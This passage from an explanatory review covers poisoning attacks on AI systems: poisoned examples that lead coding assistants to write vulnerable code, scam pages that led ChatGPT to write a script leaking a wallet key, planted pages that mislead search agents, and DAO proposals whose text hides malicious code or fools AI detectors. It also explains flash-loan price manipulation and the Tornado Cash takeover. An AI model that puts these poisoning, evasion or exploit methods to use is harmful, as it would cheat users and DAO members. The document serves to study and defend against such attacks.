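| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68/85 (80%) | 51/85 (60%) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68/85 (80%) | 34/85 (40%) |

CodeGuarder is a defence that retrieves security advice and adds it to the prompt. It helped, most of all with Qwen, but the model still received the poisoned example along with the advice.

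The false comments contributed little. Without them, the attack on Code Llama still succeeded 77 times, so the model was mostly copying the code. Rewording the requests also made little difference, with 78 successes. When Gadey and colleagues replaced the poisoned functions with secure ones, Code Llama still produced the chosen weakness 25 times, or 29%, so poisoning raised the rate by 64 percentage points. This effect is much larger than in the earlier study, at least partly because the poisoned function reached the model every time, compared with 38% of requests in that study.

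The contrast is less clear-cut than Gadey and colleagues suggest. They say the earlier attack has an average success rate of 48% and often needs several poisoned samples, but the 48% is for one model with one poisoned sample, and it counts any vulnerability rather than a chosen one. Scores also depend heavily on the judge, since the main judge scored the attack on Qwen at 80% and a second judge scored the same outputs at 100%. All three models are small, and nobody has reported results for this attack on the models that professional developers mostly use now.

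The poison occasionally affected tasks it was not intended for. On 50 unrelated requests from another benchmark, a poisoned function reached the model 8 times and led to vulnerable code 6 times.

### Why ordinary tests pass

A developer who tests the log-download function will probably request an existing log file and confirm that it arrives. The secure and vulnerable versions both pass this test. They behave differently only when someone requests a file outside the folder, and a developer who thought to test that would probably have included a check for it in the code. Attackers have good reason to keep the function working because, as Lin and colleagues point out, developers throw away code that doesn't work.

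The measurements are mostly consistent with this. In Lin and colleagues' study, one poisoned example lowered the similarity between CodeLlama's code and the secure reference version only from 0.77 to 0.75. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.75, although its share of vulnerable code rose from 26% to 42%. This evidence is indirect because they compared the text of the programs and didn't run them, but it does show how small the edit can be. Replacing one function call with another hardly affects a similarity score, but it can turn a bounded write to memory into a buffer overflow.

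Ye, Su and Qian used automatic checkers to compare the security, quality and style of code that DeepSeek-V3 wrote with poisoned and clean documentation. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference. This is weaker evidence that the checkers miss the attack than it appears, because the attack had succeeded on that model only 27%, 16% and 2% of the time for the three libraries they checked. Most of the programs written with poisoned documentation therefore didn't import a malicious package. The checkers would still be unsuited to detecting the attack, because they examine the developer's code and the danger is in the package it imports. A malicious package could pass every call on to the real library and return correct charts.

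Testing also comes too late if a malicious package runs its code during installation. Bagmar and Saraf recommend automatically checking each package's name, source and version before the agent installs it, and report that this closes most of the gap they found. A list of approved packages would be stricter, but Ye, Su and Qian worry that it would entrench the few libraries that assistants already favour. Neither measure would catch the log-download function, because it needs no package. Somebody has to write a test that requests a file the user shouldn't be able to read.

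## Web pages that led ChatGPT to recommend fraudulent services

Those attacks on coding assistants all took place in tests, but in November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader who posts as r_cky0 lost about $2,500 after running code that ChatGPT wrote for him. The code sent his wallet's private key to a fraudulent service.

### The Solana trading bot

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case from the trader's published conversation with ChatGPT. He asked for a Python script to buy a particular token, and ChatGPT wrote one for Ethereum. When he explained that the token was on Solana, another blockchain, ChatGPT wrote a general script that used a legitimate library. He then specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular site for trading new tokens on Solana.

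Pump.fun had no official API through which programs could place trades, but other companies and scammers offered their own. ChatGPT's next script sent orders to a fraudulent API and included a line for the trader's private key. A genuine service never needs this key, because the user's own computer signs each transaction and sends only the signature.

The script crashed at first, and the trader returned to ChatGPT several times to fix it. Once it ran, the scammers emptied his wallet within 30 minutes. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, he had used his main wallet and later blamed being in a hurry. While debugging, he had several chances to notice that the script sent his key to a stranger, but he was looking for the cause of error messages, and sending the key didn't trigger any.

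The scammers had spread documentation for their API across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a site where developers share APIs. It explained how to buy tokens from Pump.fun on Solana, almost exactly what the trader had requested. GitHub removed a repository after the trader reported it. However, a domain record published by the security firm Gridinsoft shows that someone registered the scam's name with a different domain ending on 23 November, two days after he went public. Chen and colleagues found the service still online in August 2025.

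### Training data or web search?

Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, warned that the case showed the danger of poisoned training data. CryptoSlate's editors disagreed in a note on their article *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*. They concluded that ChatGPT had found the scam with its new web search and failed to recognise it, because a screenshot of the conversation showed a "sources" section. Chen and colleagues and heise online also treat the case as one of poisoned training data.

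The dates support the editors' account. Xian said the scam's domain was two months old, which means it was registered around September 2024. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data. If the trader was using GPT-4o, the model could not have learned the address in training because the domain had not yet been registered.

This isn't quite conclusive. The sources section shows that ChatGPT searched, but not which page supplied the address, and OpenAI may have updated the model with later data. Two checks would settle the question:

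- whether the pages ChatGPT cited contained the scam's address
- whether the same version of the model produces the address with search switched off

Nobody appears to have published either. The answer affects the remedy, since deleting the scam's pages wouldn't remove an address that a model had memorised.

### The Scam2Prompt audit

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the trader's loss was a fluke. Their audit, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested what models write with search switched off, so it measures a different risk from the one that probably caused the loss.

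Chen and colleagues started with two public lists of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that still loaded. Three language models wrote about 265,000 coding requests that matched the pages' content. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for the requests. The researchers counted a program as malicious if it contained a web address that at least one of three scam detectors flagged. On average, 4.24% of the programs were malicious, with rates from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on which models wrote the request and the code.

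Ordinary developers would see a lower rate, because the requests were written under instructions to lead a model to one specific scam page. Even so, the models produced more than 40,000 malicious programs, and none of the requests tried to trick them.

Chen and colleagues then built a harder test from 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed, and ran it on seven models released in 2025. They describe it as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such failures happen in normal use.

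| Model | Malicious code, all 1,377 requests | Refused | Malicious code, 637 requests that every model completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 49.1% |

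Gemini 2.5 Pro came first largely because it refused so many requests. On the requests that every model completed, the difference between it and GPT-5 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data at scale, which may be true, but their test can't distinguish an address the model memorised from one it guessed. In their worked example, the request is for a script that uses a Bitcoin-mixing service, and the service's name in the request is also the web address that the detectors flagged. A model could copy the address from the request. Grok's code labelled the address as an assumption for the user to verify.

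The sample requests in the conference slides by Chen and colleagues all name a service too. One asks for a scam site's odds on Trump ending the Ukraine war in 90 days. That page probably dates from well after October 2023, yet GPT-4o still produced a malicious address, so it probably guessed the address. The trader never named the scam, only Pump.fun, which is legitimate.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe. The share of malicious programs fell from 50.04% to 29.41%. Because they added the search tool and the instruction together, it's unclear how much search contributed by itself. In some of the remaining failures, the search found nothing about the site or nothing that clearly identified it as a scam.

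Search therefore helped in this test, although it had probably led the trader to the scam. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the scams in the test had been on public blocklists for some time, so a search could find warnings about them, whereas the trader's scam was two months old.

Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address against scam databases before showing code to the user. This would catch far more than general content filters do. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. But databases can't list scams that nobody has found yet. The audit found 62 active sites that were missing from a major blocklist, whose maintainers then added them.

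### Fake shops for a closed retailer

Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration in January 2026. The fashion chain Next absorbed it, and its official website disappeared. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that when Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, later asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the retailer's site.

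*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, from the British consumer protection body National Trading Standards, reports that scam sites take payment for goods that never arrive and that AI recommendations bring them hundreds of visitors a day. It doesn't explain how the traffic was measured or give a figure for losses.

Outdated and planted information both contributed to this scam. People still searched for the brand, and many genuine older pages presumably still described it as a working shop. The copies offered handbags for sale, which those pages did not, and had no official site to compete with. TechSpot calls the lack of an official site central to the scam.

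Of the five fake sites that National Trading Standards lists, four imitate Russell & Bromley and one imitates Dunelm, a homeware chain that is still trading, so the fakes don't depend on the real site being gone. A shopper or an agent could check the Dunelm copy against the real site. For Russell & Bromley, they would need to search for news about the company, which would show that any site claiming to be its official shop was suspect.

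The evidence again suggests that the recommendations came from web search. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reports that ChatGPT's answer gave products, prices and links to sources, and that some of the links led to the fake sites. National Trading Standards instead attributes the recommendations to poisoned training data, and Ask Silver raises the same possibility.

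### The invented hot-dog contest

No genuine page existed for Pump.fun's missing API or Russell & Bromley's missing website. In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how little it takes to fill such a gap. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist.

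Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating Germain's ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as genuine. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, so he added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it as more serious.

Security writer Schneier (2026) quotes this account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The title wrongly blames training data, as do the explanations of the two scams. Companies don't retrain and release their models within a day of a blog post, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching.

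Germain's page influenced ChatGPT because no other pages competed with it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google recorded almost no search interest in the topic. This fits the database experiments in which planted texts lost most of their effect once several passages gave the correct answer.

A failed attempt to imitate Germain supports the same explanation. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that other pages were by then repeating his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he's right, an article debunking a claim can help it stay in AI answers. This is one journalist's guess about one failed attempt, and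 it needs a proper test.

Germain also invented a group of traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for them during the recording, and Google's AI summary described two of the officers as real people.

Companies use the same method to sell products. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first in about 44% of cases. Such posts are hard to filter out because everything in them except the ranking may be honest.

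### How often search agents accept a planted page

These cases show that a planted page can work, but not how often. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, apparently published only as a blog post, reports that an agent returned the planted answer to about 80% of questions when researchers put a planted document directly into its search results. When the agent had to find the document among more than 100,000 clean ones, the figure was 22.9%.

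The agents used two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The questions came from BrowseComp, a difficult test that requires several searches to identify something from a list of clues. To get plausible false answers, the researchers ran four other models on the questions and collected their mistakes. After filtering, 641 questions remained. A language model then wrote documents supporting each mistake.

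In the first test, accuracy fell from above 20% to nearly zero, and it made little difference whether the planted document appeared in the agent's first search or its fifth. In the second test, the researchers added one document per question to the collection and let the agent search. The 22.9% figure is for the larger model, whose accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%.

The 80% figure is therefore the chance that an agent accepts a planted document it has already retrieved, while the 22.9% figure also includes the chance of retrieving it. Acceptance and retrieval correspond to the generation and retrieval conditions in PoisonedRAG. If the agent accepted planted documents equally often in both tests, it retrieved one for roughly 29% of the questions (0.229 ÷ 0.80).

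That share would change with the search engine. Salesforce used BM25, a retriever that matches words. *BrowseComp-Plus*, the benchmark that supplied the fixed collection of documents, reports that GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% with a retriever that compares meanings instead. A better retriever might also find more of the planted documents, as happened in the tests with vulnerable code.

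An attacker also doesn't need to know the exact question. Salesforce tested a version with three documents per question, each supporting only one fact from the question, and the larger model still gave the planted answer 18.5% of the time.

The questions were hard, though, which made the agents easier to mislead. Even without planted documents, the larger model answered only about one in five correctly. With them, its accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points, but 22.9% of its answers were planted ones, so many of those probably replaced other wrong answers. An agent might be harder to mislead if it could easily find the right answer.

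After reading a planted document, the agents made fewer searches and reported higher confidence. They mostly stopped looking for other answers and tried to confirm the planted one, and they often reported it even when they had found no support. An operator who accepts only confident answers could therefore let more planted answers through.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) found a similar problem in frontier models. It tested them on artificial collections of web pages, with one false page placed at the top of the search results. Every model's accuracy collapsed, even though the models could search the truthful pages without limit, and their stated confidence stayed high. Unlike Salesforce's agents, these models searched about as much as they did without the false page. Some failed after very few searches and others after many, so requiring an agent to search more may not be enough.

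Getting a new page to the top of real search results is difficult, but an attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested this with agents that write research reports. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of Reddit threads, which were typically 1,000 words long. The added text made up at most 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. When an agent did retrieve an altered thread, its report mentioned the planted content 52.5% of the time for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink, which filters passages by similarity before it writes.

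## Misleading and superseded governance proposals

A DAO's governance forum is vulnerable because strangers can add text that an agent later reads. Its archive also mixes drafts, rejected proposals and replaced settings with the current rules.

### The life of a proposal

A member usually starts by posting a draft proposal on the forum. Many DAOs then hold an informal poll, or temperature check, often on Snapshot, a website that counts votes outside the blockchain. In *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) say these early steps are often only conventions. The vote on the blockchain is often the only compulsory step, so a proposer may be able to skip the forum.

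A member with enough tokens starts the binding vote by submitting a proposal to the governance contract. The proposal contains a description in ordinary language and the code the contract will run if the vote passes. After a delay, the contract records how many votes each member controls, and voting opens. The delay is 13,140 blocks (about 44 hours) at Compound, a lending service, and one block at ENS, a naming service. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and turnout reaches a minimum called the quorum.

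Many DAOs impose a waiting period, or timelock, after a proposal passes, which gives members a last chance to inspect the code before it runs. In some DAOs, a guardian can cancel a malicious proposal before execution. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reviews ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to try to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. Someone at Yuan Finance also had a veto but didn't use it, and the attack succeeded.

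Executing a proposal changes the contract, but a later proposal can change it again. The earlier proposal then stays in the archive with the status "executed", even though its setting no longer applies.

### Finding the current rule

Suppose a lending service has a supply cap, a limit on how much of a token called wstETH it accepts as collateral. Its archive contains four texts about the cap.

| Date | Text | Proposed cap | Outcome |
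|---|---|---|---|
| January | Forum draft | 8,000 | Never reached a vote |
| March | Proposal A | 5,000 | Executed |
| June | Proposal B | 12,000 | Rejected |
| September | Proposal C | 3,000 | Executed |

A user asks an agent to draft a proposal that raises the cap by 10%. All four texts discuss the same cap in similar words, so their similarity scores are almost equal. Proposal B could easily come first because its author also argued for raising the cap. If the agent takes 12,000 as the current cap, it will propose 13,200 instead of 3,300. The service would then accept four times as much of the token as the user intended, and its lenders could lose far more if the token's price collapsed.

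Searching only executed proposals would exclude B but still return both A and C. Choosing the newer one works here, but a search can miss a change that a proposal bundles with others. Of 155 executed Compound proposals in one test set, 105 combined several actions.

The lending contract stores the current cap, so the agent can read 3,000 directly from the blockchain. The governance contract records the status of each proposal, so the agent can see that B failed and check whether an approved change is waiting in the timelock. Proposal A's validity interval ended when C was executed, even if nobody edited A's page. An agent can check price settings approved by vote the same way.

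Some decisions leave no such record. For example, a vote on grant policy may trigger no code. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) add in *Slaying the Dragon* that the DAO may not honour the result when members vote outside the blockchain. An agent has to rely on text for these decisions, and on people to confirm that the text still applies.

### The Tornado Cash takeover

Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. Holders of its TORN token govern it through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). On 20 May 2023, they approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as an earlier one but gave an attacker control of the DAO, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*. The accounts describe a failure by human voters and don't mention AI.

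A Tornado Cash proposal is a smart contract. The proposer publishes its code and gives its address to the governance contract. According to Composable Security's *understanding the tornado cash governance attack*, anyone can execute the proposal once it passes, and the governance contract then runs whatever code is at that address as if it were its own. Members therefore voted for an address and assumed that the code there would not change.

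The attacker bought TORN and imitated the earlier proposal. 0xvj (2023), in *tornado cash goveranance takeover*, identifies the important difference as an extra function, emergencyStop, that let the attacker delete the proposal contract. Putting different code at the same address required a further trick. Ethereum normally calculates a new contract's address as

address = hash(creator's address, creator's nonce)

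where the nonce counts the contracts the creator has made. The new contract's code isn't part of the formula. The attacker had made the proposal with another contract, and deleted both after the vote. A second way of creating contracts, which doesn't use the nonce, let the attacker restore the creator at its old address with its count reset. The next contract it made therefore got the address that members had approved, but contained different code.

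The new code credited 10,000 TORN to each address the attacker had prepared. According to Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance*, this gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones. Behnke estimates that the attacker took 483,000 TORN, worth about $2.17 million, though other estimates are lower. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that on 26 May members voted 517,000 to none for the attacker's own proposal to return control.

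Members could have found the extra function by comparing the new code with the old. Simulating the proposal during the vote would have been less useful because the harmless version was still in place. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* notes that token holders had not voted for the code that ran. The description was therefore weak evidence of what the proposal would do, and even the code was reliable only if nobody could replace it. An expert quoted in Fortune's *hacker drained 1 million dollars from tornado cash governance system* (2023) said that proposals needed audits but the industry had no such practice.

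Ethereum restricted contract deletion in March 2024, so this exact trick no longer works there. But copying an approved proposal needs no technical trick. In 2022, someone tried to take over the DAO YAM with a proposal that reused an old description, but YAM blocked it. An agent that looks for precedents is especially vulnerable to this, because it would find that members really had approved almost the same text before, and might treat that as a reason to approve it again.

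### Comparing descriptions with code

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, checked 25,051 proposals for mismatches between description and code. A small language model picked out the sentences about code, and a parser reduced each one to an action, its target and its parameters, such as the amount of a transfer. Another program decoded the function calls in the proposal. A proposal passed the check only if its description covered every function and parameter.

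Only 2,536 proposals passed, so about 90% failed. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as "over 60%", which doesn't match the paper's own counts.) Most failures were omissions, which makes the rate less alarming. The method found no description of the code in 16,497 cases, 14,601 of them from one platform, Aragon. Outside Aragon, about 20% of proposals passed. The method never found a description that explicitly ruled out something the code did.

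The method also flagged all 13 real attacks that Ma and colleagues tried it on. It caught Tornado Cash through a separate check for code that can change. The other 12 are weak evidence. Members would soon learn to ignore warnings on 90% of proposals, but a method that issued them at random would still catch all 12 about 28% of the time.

In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a more selective detector. It copies the state of the blockchain just after someone submits a proposal, simulates the vote and execution, and lists every resulting change. A language model must then quote the part of the proposal's description that justifies each change. For risky actions such as transfers, the quotation must include an address, an amount or a named operation.

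Requiring the models to look for evidence helped them catch many more mismatches. The table shows the share of mismatches that four models caught in a set of 144 proposals, before the researchers added the stricter rule for risky actions.

| Model | Asked directly about hidden behaviour | Asked for evidence for each action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 64.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.4% | 93.7% |
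| Claude Fable 5 | 35.1% | 85.7% |

Claude Fable 5, one of the newest models tested, did worst when asked directly, so a DAO can't assume that a stronger model will notice a mismatch without being told how to look for one. When these four models used the evidence method, 16% to 24% of their alarms were false.

On 3,864 labelled proposals, the complete system caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its alarms were correct. Cai and colleagues then scanned 10,190 executed proposals. The system flagged 671, and reviewers confirmed 544 mismatches, judging 69 malicious and 475 careless. In the DAO Pepe Cash, a proposer copied the style of an earlier approved proposal and described a transfer of about 4 trillion tokens to a marketing wallet, but the code sent 12.62 trillion to the attacker. Members of another DAO, Aggregated Finance, approved a transfer of 90 ETH described only by the letter "a".

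The confirmed mismatches make up about 5% of the proposals scanned, compared with 90% in the earlier study, probably mainly because the two studies used different standards. Ma and colleagues required a description of every parameter, whereas Cai and colleagues accepted a description from which a reader could infer each action.

An attacker can also write the description to fool the detector. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 84 malicious descriptions, and counted an attack as failed if the detector flagged it or a simulated voter could still see the danger. About 80% of attacks failed when the attacker knew only the general method, and about 70% when it had the detector's exact instructions. Commands hidden in descriptions changed up to 68% of verdicts, but only 4% once the system marked the description as untrusted data. The attacker and the detector used the same model, so a stronger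 attacker might do better.

The detector would probably also have missed the switch at Tornado Cash, because it simulates the code present when voting starts. It can't recognise a harmful proposal if the description is honest. In 2024, a large holder known as Humpy used purchased votes to pass a proposal that sent some of Compound's reserves to a vault under Humpy's control. An agent that checked only whether the description matched the code could have approved it.

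### What DAO-AI's voting record measures

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) had an agent choose how to vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Balancer, Aura and Aave supplied 72% of the proposals. The agent used GPT-4o-mini and received a link to each proposal on Snapshot. It collected the text, forum comments, the progress of the vote and market data, then chose an option and explained its choice.

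The researchers measured agreement with human voters in two ways. Token agreement is the share of voting power that chose the same option as the agent:

A = Σᵢ wᵢ · 𝟙[voteᵢ = AI] / Σᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the voting power of voter i. Headcount agreement gives every voter equal weight:

H = (number of voters who chose the agent's option) / (number of voters)

If one member with 70 tokens votes yes and two members with 15 tokens each vote no, an agent that votes yes scores 0.70 on the measure that counts tokens and 0.33 on the measure that counts members. DAO-AI averaged 0.91 on both.

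The agent also matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human who had voted on at least five proposals. However, most of these votes were easy to predict, because the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where it received 60% or less, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. That figure is uncertain because some of the recorded outcomes may be wrong. The winning option averaged only 37% of the voting power in those votes, which is strangely low when most of them were simple for-or-against votes.

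Seeing the vote in progress made little difference, as the agent matched 91.7% of outcomes even with only the information available at the start. There is little sign that its choices were better for the DAOs than those of members. Token prices rose after roughly half of the decisions it supported, about the same share as for the decisions members adopted.

Agreement with past votes can't show whether an agent resists deception, because the majority's vote counts as correct even when voters were deceived. An agent that approved the Tornado Cash proposal, for example, would have been marked correct. DAO-AI's tools also didn't examine the code that a proposal would run, and Capponi and colleagues left adversarial tests for future work.

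The agent is instructed to retrieve similar past proposals and treat a later fall in the token's price, or in the funds held by the service, as a sign of failure. An attacker could exploit this by copying a proposal that had preceded a rise in either, so that the agent would find an encouraging precedent. A useful test would mix such copies with genuine proposals and count how many of the copies the agent approved.

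### How AgentDAO writes proposals

Other agents help members write proposals. *AgentDAO* (Ao, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into proposal code. It first labels the parts of the request, such as the action, the token and the blockchain. It then retrieves worked examples, each pairing an earlier request with a short program in DAOLang, a simplified language for DAO actions. GPT-4o uses these examples to write a new program, which the system converts into function calls and simulates.

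The retrieval step chooses examples that together cover as many of the request's labels as possible, and it uses similarity only to break ties. Suppose a member wants to change a supply cap on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. The first example might show how to change a cap on Ethereum. Another cap change on Ethereum would be similar but cover no new labels, so the system would next choose an example that shows how to send an instruction to Arbitrum.

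Ao and colleagues tested the system on 155 executed Compound proposals from 2023 and 2024. With four examples, it produced the right code, or different code with the same effect, for 139 of them (89.7%). The rate fell to 74.8% when the four examples were chosen by similarity alone, and to 7% without examples. The system therefore depends almost entirely on what it retrieves, but the researchers didn't test outdated or planted examples.

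The simulation should catch many errors that such examples cause, because it checks whether the code does what the member requested. But it can't detect when the request relies on outdated information. If a member mistook the rejected cap of 12,000 for the current one and asked for 13,200, AgentDAO could write correct code for that request, and the simulation would confirm that the cap rose to 13,200.

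### Should agents vote?

Supporters of AI delegates, agents that vote on a member's behalf, point to low turnout. Balietti and colleagues cite an average participation rate of 6.3% in DAOs, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. Most members also can't read all the technical proposals. An agent could study every one and vote according to its owner's preferences, even when the owner is away. Ailve DAO is trying to go further with an agent that manages proposals, votes and pays out funds automatically.

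In 2023, an attacker exploited inattentive voters at Synthetify, a service on Solana. The attacker submitted more than 20 spam proposals over two months and found that nobody else voted. The attacker then hid malicious code in another proposal, which passed after seven days without opposition, and Synthetify lost about $230,000. The approval of a proposal described only as "a" suggests that human voters don't review proposals carefully, and even a fairly weak agent might have noticed the attack.

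The main objection is that attackers can manipulate an AI delegate. An attacker who knows which model a delegate uses can test hundreds of proposal descriptions in private and submit one that works, whereas human delegates may be hard to predict. If many members rely on the same model, the same description could win all their votes. Higher turnout would then make the DAO easier to capture. Balietti and colleagues also worry that agents are opaque, leave people with little control and may miss changes in conditions outside the DAO.

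There is little practical experience to settle the argument. None of the studies and incident reports discussed here describes a loss or a wrong vote caused by an AI that relied on a stale proposal. This is only weak reassurance, because few agents take part in governance yet. Xia and colleagues found only isolated research on AI in governance and no unified account of its security.

For now, it seems safer to have agents read proposals and raise alarms than to let them vote. Cai and colleagues intend their detector for this role, with people reviewing what it flags. A false alarm then takes some of a reviewer's time, and a fooled agent doesn't add votes to the attacker's side. But an alarm helps only if someone can act on it. At Synthetify, the attacker had bought more tokens than the three largest holders had, so a warning would have worked only if enough other voters had turned out within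 seven days.

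## Manipulated price feeds

An agent can check a supply cap by reading it from the blockchain, because the contract enforces whatever number it stores. A price on the blockchain is less reliable, because it may accurately record a trade that someone made only to distort the price.

### How an exchange pool sets its price

Many blockchain exchanges don't match buyers with sellers. Instead, a smart contract holds a pool of two tokens and trades with anyone under the rule

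x · y = k

where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and k stays constant when people trade. The price of the first token in terms of the second is y/x.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so k is 2 billion and one ETH costs $2,000. A trader adds another 2,000,000 USDC, bringing the pool to 4,000,000 USDC. If we ignore fees, the rule leaves the pool with 500 ETH (2 billion ÷ 4 million), and the trader receives the other 500. The price is now 4,000,000 ÷ 500 = $8,000.

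An agent lends up to 75% of the value of a borrower's collateral and takes the collateral's price from this pool. When someone deposits 100 ETH, the agent reads the pool and does the arithmetic correctly, but it values the deposit at $800,000 and lends $600,000. Everywhere else, 100 ETH is worth $200,000, so the borrower can abandon the collateral and leave the lender $400,000 short.

Doubling the USDC quadrupled the price because it also halved the ETH. In general, multiplying the USDC by m multiplies the price by m². The trader pays an average of m times the old price ($4,000 in this case), which is less than the final price because each ETH costs more than the one before. But the lender values every ETH at the final price. If the lender lends a share L of that value, a trader who deposits the purchased ETH profits whenever L · m is more than 1. If L is 75%, raising the price by about 78%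 is enough.

A large pool is the best protection. Quadrupling the price always takes as much USDC as the pool already holds, which is $2 million here but would be $2 billion in a pool a thousand times larger. Tokens that few people trade tend to have small pools, so their prices are the easiest to manipulate.

### Flash loans

The attacker can borrow the $2 million through a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction either completes in full or has no effect, so if the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels every step, including the loan. The lender can therefore offer large sums to strangers at little risk.

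*Auto.gov* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) outlines how an attacker can combine a flash loan with a distorted price. With the numbers above, the attacker borrows 2,000,000 USDC, buys the 500 ETH and deposits all of it with a lending contract that uses the pool as its only price source. The contract values the deposit at $4 million and lends $3 million. The attacker repays the flash loan and keeps $1 million, less fees. The lending contract is left with ETH worth $1 million, a loss of $2 million. The other $1 million of that loss goes to traders who then sell ETH to the overpriced pool.

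The attack works only if the lender reads the price and pays out within that one transaction. A smart contract can do this, but a language model can't because it runs outside the blockchain and has to send a separate transaction afterwards.

Attackers can also use flash loans to exploit a price that nobody has manipulated. Moonwell is a lending service on Base, a network built on Ethereum. According to Anthias Labs' *Moonwell Oracle Exploit Timeline*, Moonwell's feeds priced three tokens below their exchange prices on 10 October 2025. An attacker deposited flash-loaned funds as collateral, borrowed the underpriced tokens up to 85–88% of the collateral's value, and sold them for more than the flash loan. Exchange prices must have been at least 14% above the feeds' prices for this to work (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14). The attacker repeated this several times.

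### What a time average does

A common defence is to use the average price over a recent period, weighted by how long each price lasted. A price that returns to normal within the same transaction lasts no time, so a flash loan can't affect the average.

An attacker with real money can hold the price at $8,000 from one block to the next, which on Ethereum takes 12 seconds. Thirty minutes contain 150 blocks, so the arithmetic mean becomes

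(149 × $2,000 + 1 × $8,000) / 150 = $2,040

At that price, the agent lends $153,000 against the 100 ETH, less than the collateral is worth. The attacker would have to hold the price at $8,000 for 17 blocks, about three and a half minutes, before the loan exceeded $200,000. Meanwhile, anyone could sell ETH to the pool at four times its value, so the attacker would have to keep buying to hold the price up.

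The arithmetic mean is still vulnerable to extreme prices. If the attacker raised the price 200-fold for one block, the mean would reach about $4,650. Raising the price that far would require about $26 million in this pool, but far less in a small one. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the prices, would rise only to about $2,070.

Averaging also delays the response to real changes. Suppose ETH falls from $2,000 to $1,200 on every exchange and stays there. Five minutes later, the 30-minute mean is still $1,867, so the agent lends $140,000 against 100 ETH worth $120,000. For the first 15 minutes after the fall, new loans exceed the value of their collateral, and borrowers can exploit the average much as they could exploit a frozen price read through latestAnswer. A longer average makes manipulation more expensive but prolongs this delay, so no single length is safe against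 both problems.

### Mango Markets

The best-documented manipulation took place in October 2022 at Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on Solana. According to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, Avraham Eisenberg bought large amounts of Mango's token, MNGO, on the three exchanges that supplied its price feed, and the reported price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes. Eisenberg also held contracts that gained value as MNGO rose, and he used them as collateral to withdraw over $110 million, most of what other users had deposited.

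A flash loan couldn't have funded the purchases, because they were spread over half an hour. A time average would have helped less than in the ETH example. If the price rose steadily to 13 times its starting level, a 30-minute mean would still have reached about seven times the starting level. Taking prices from three exchanges didn't help either, because Eisenberg bought on all of them.

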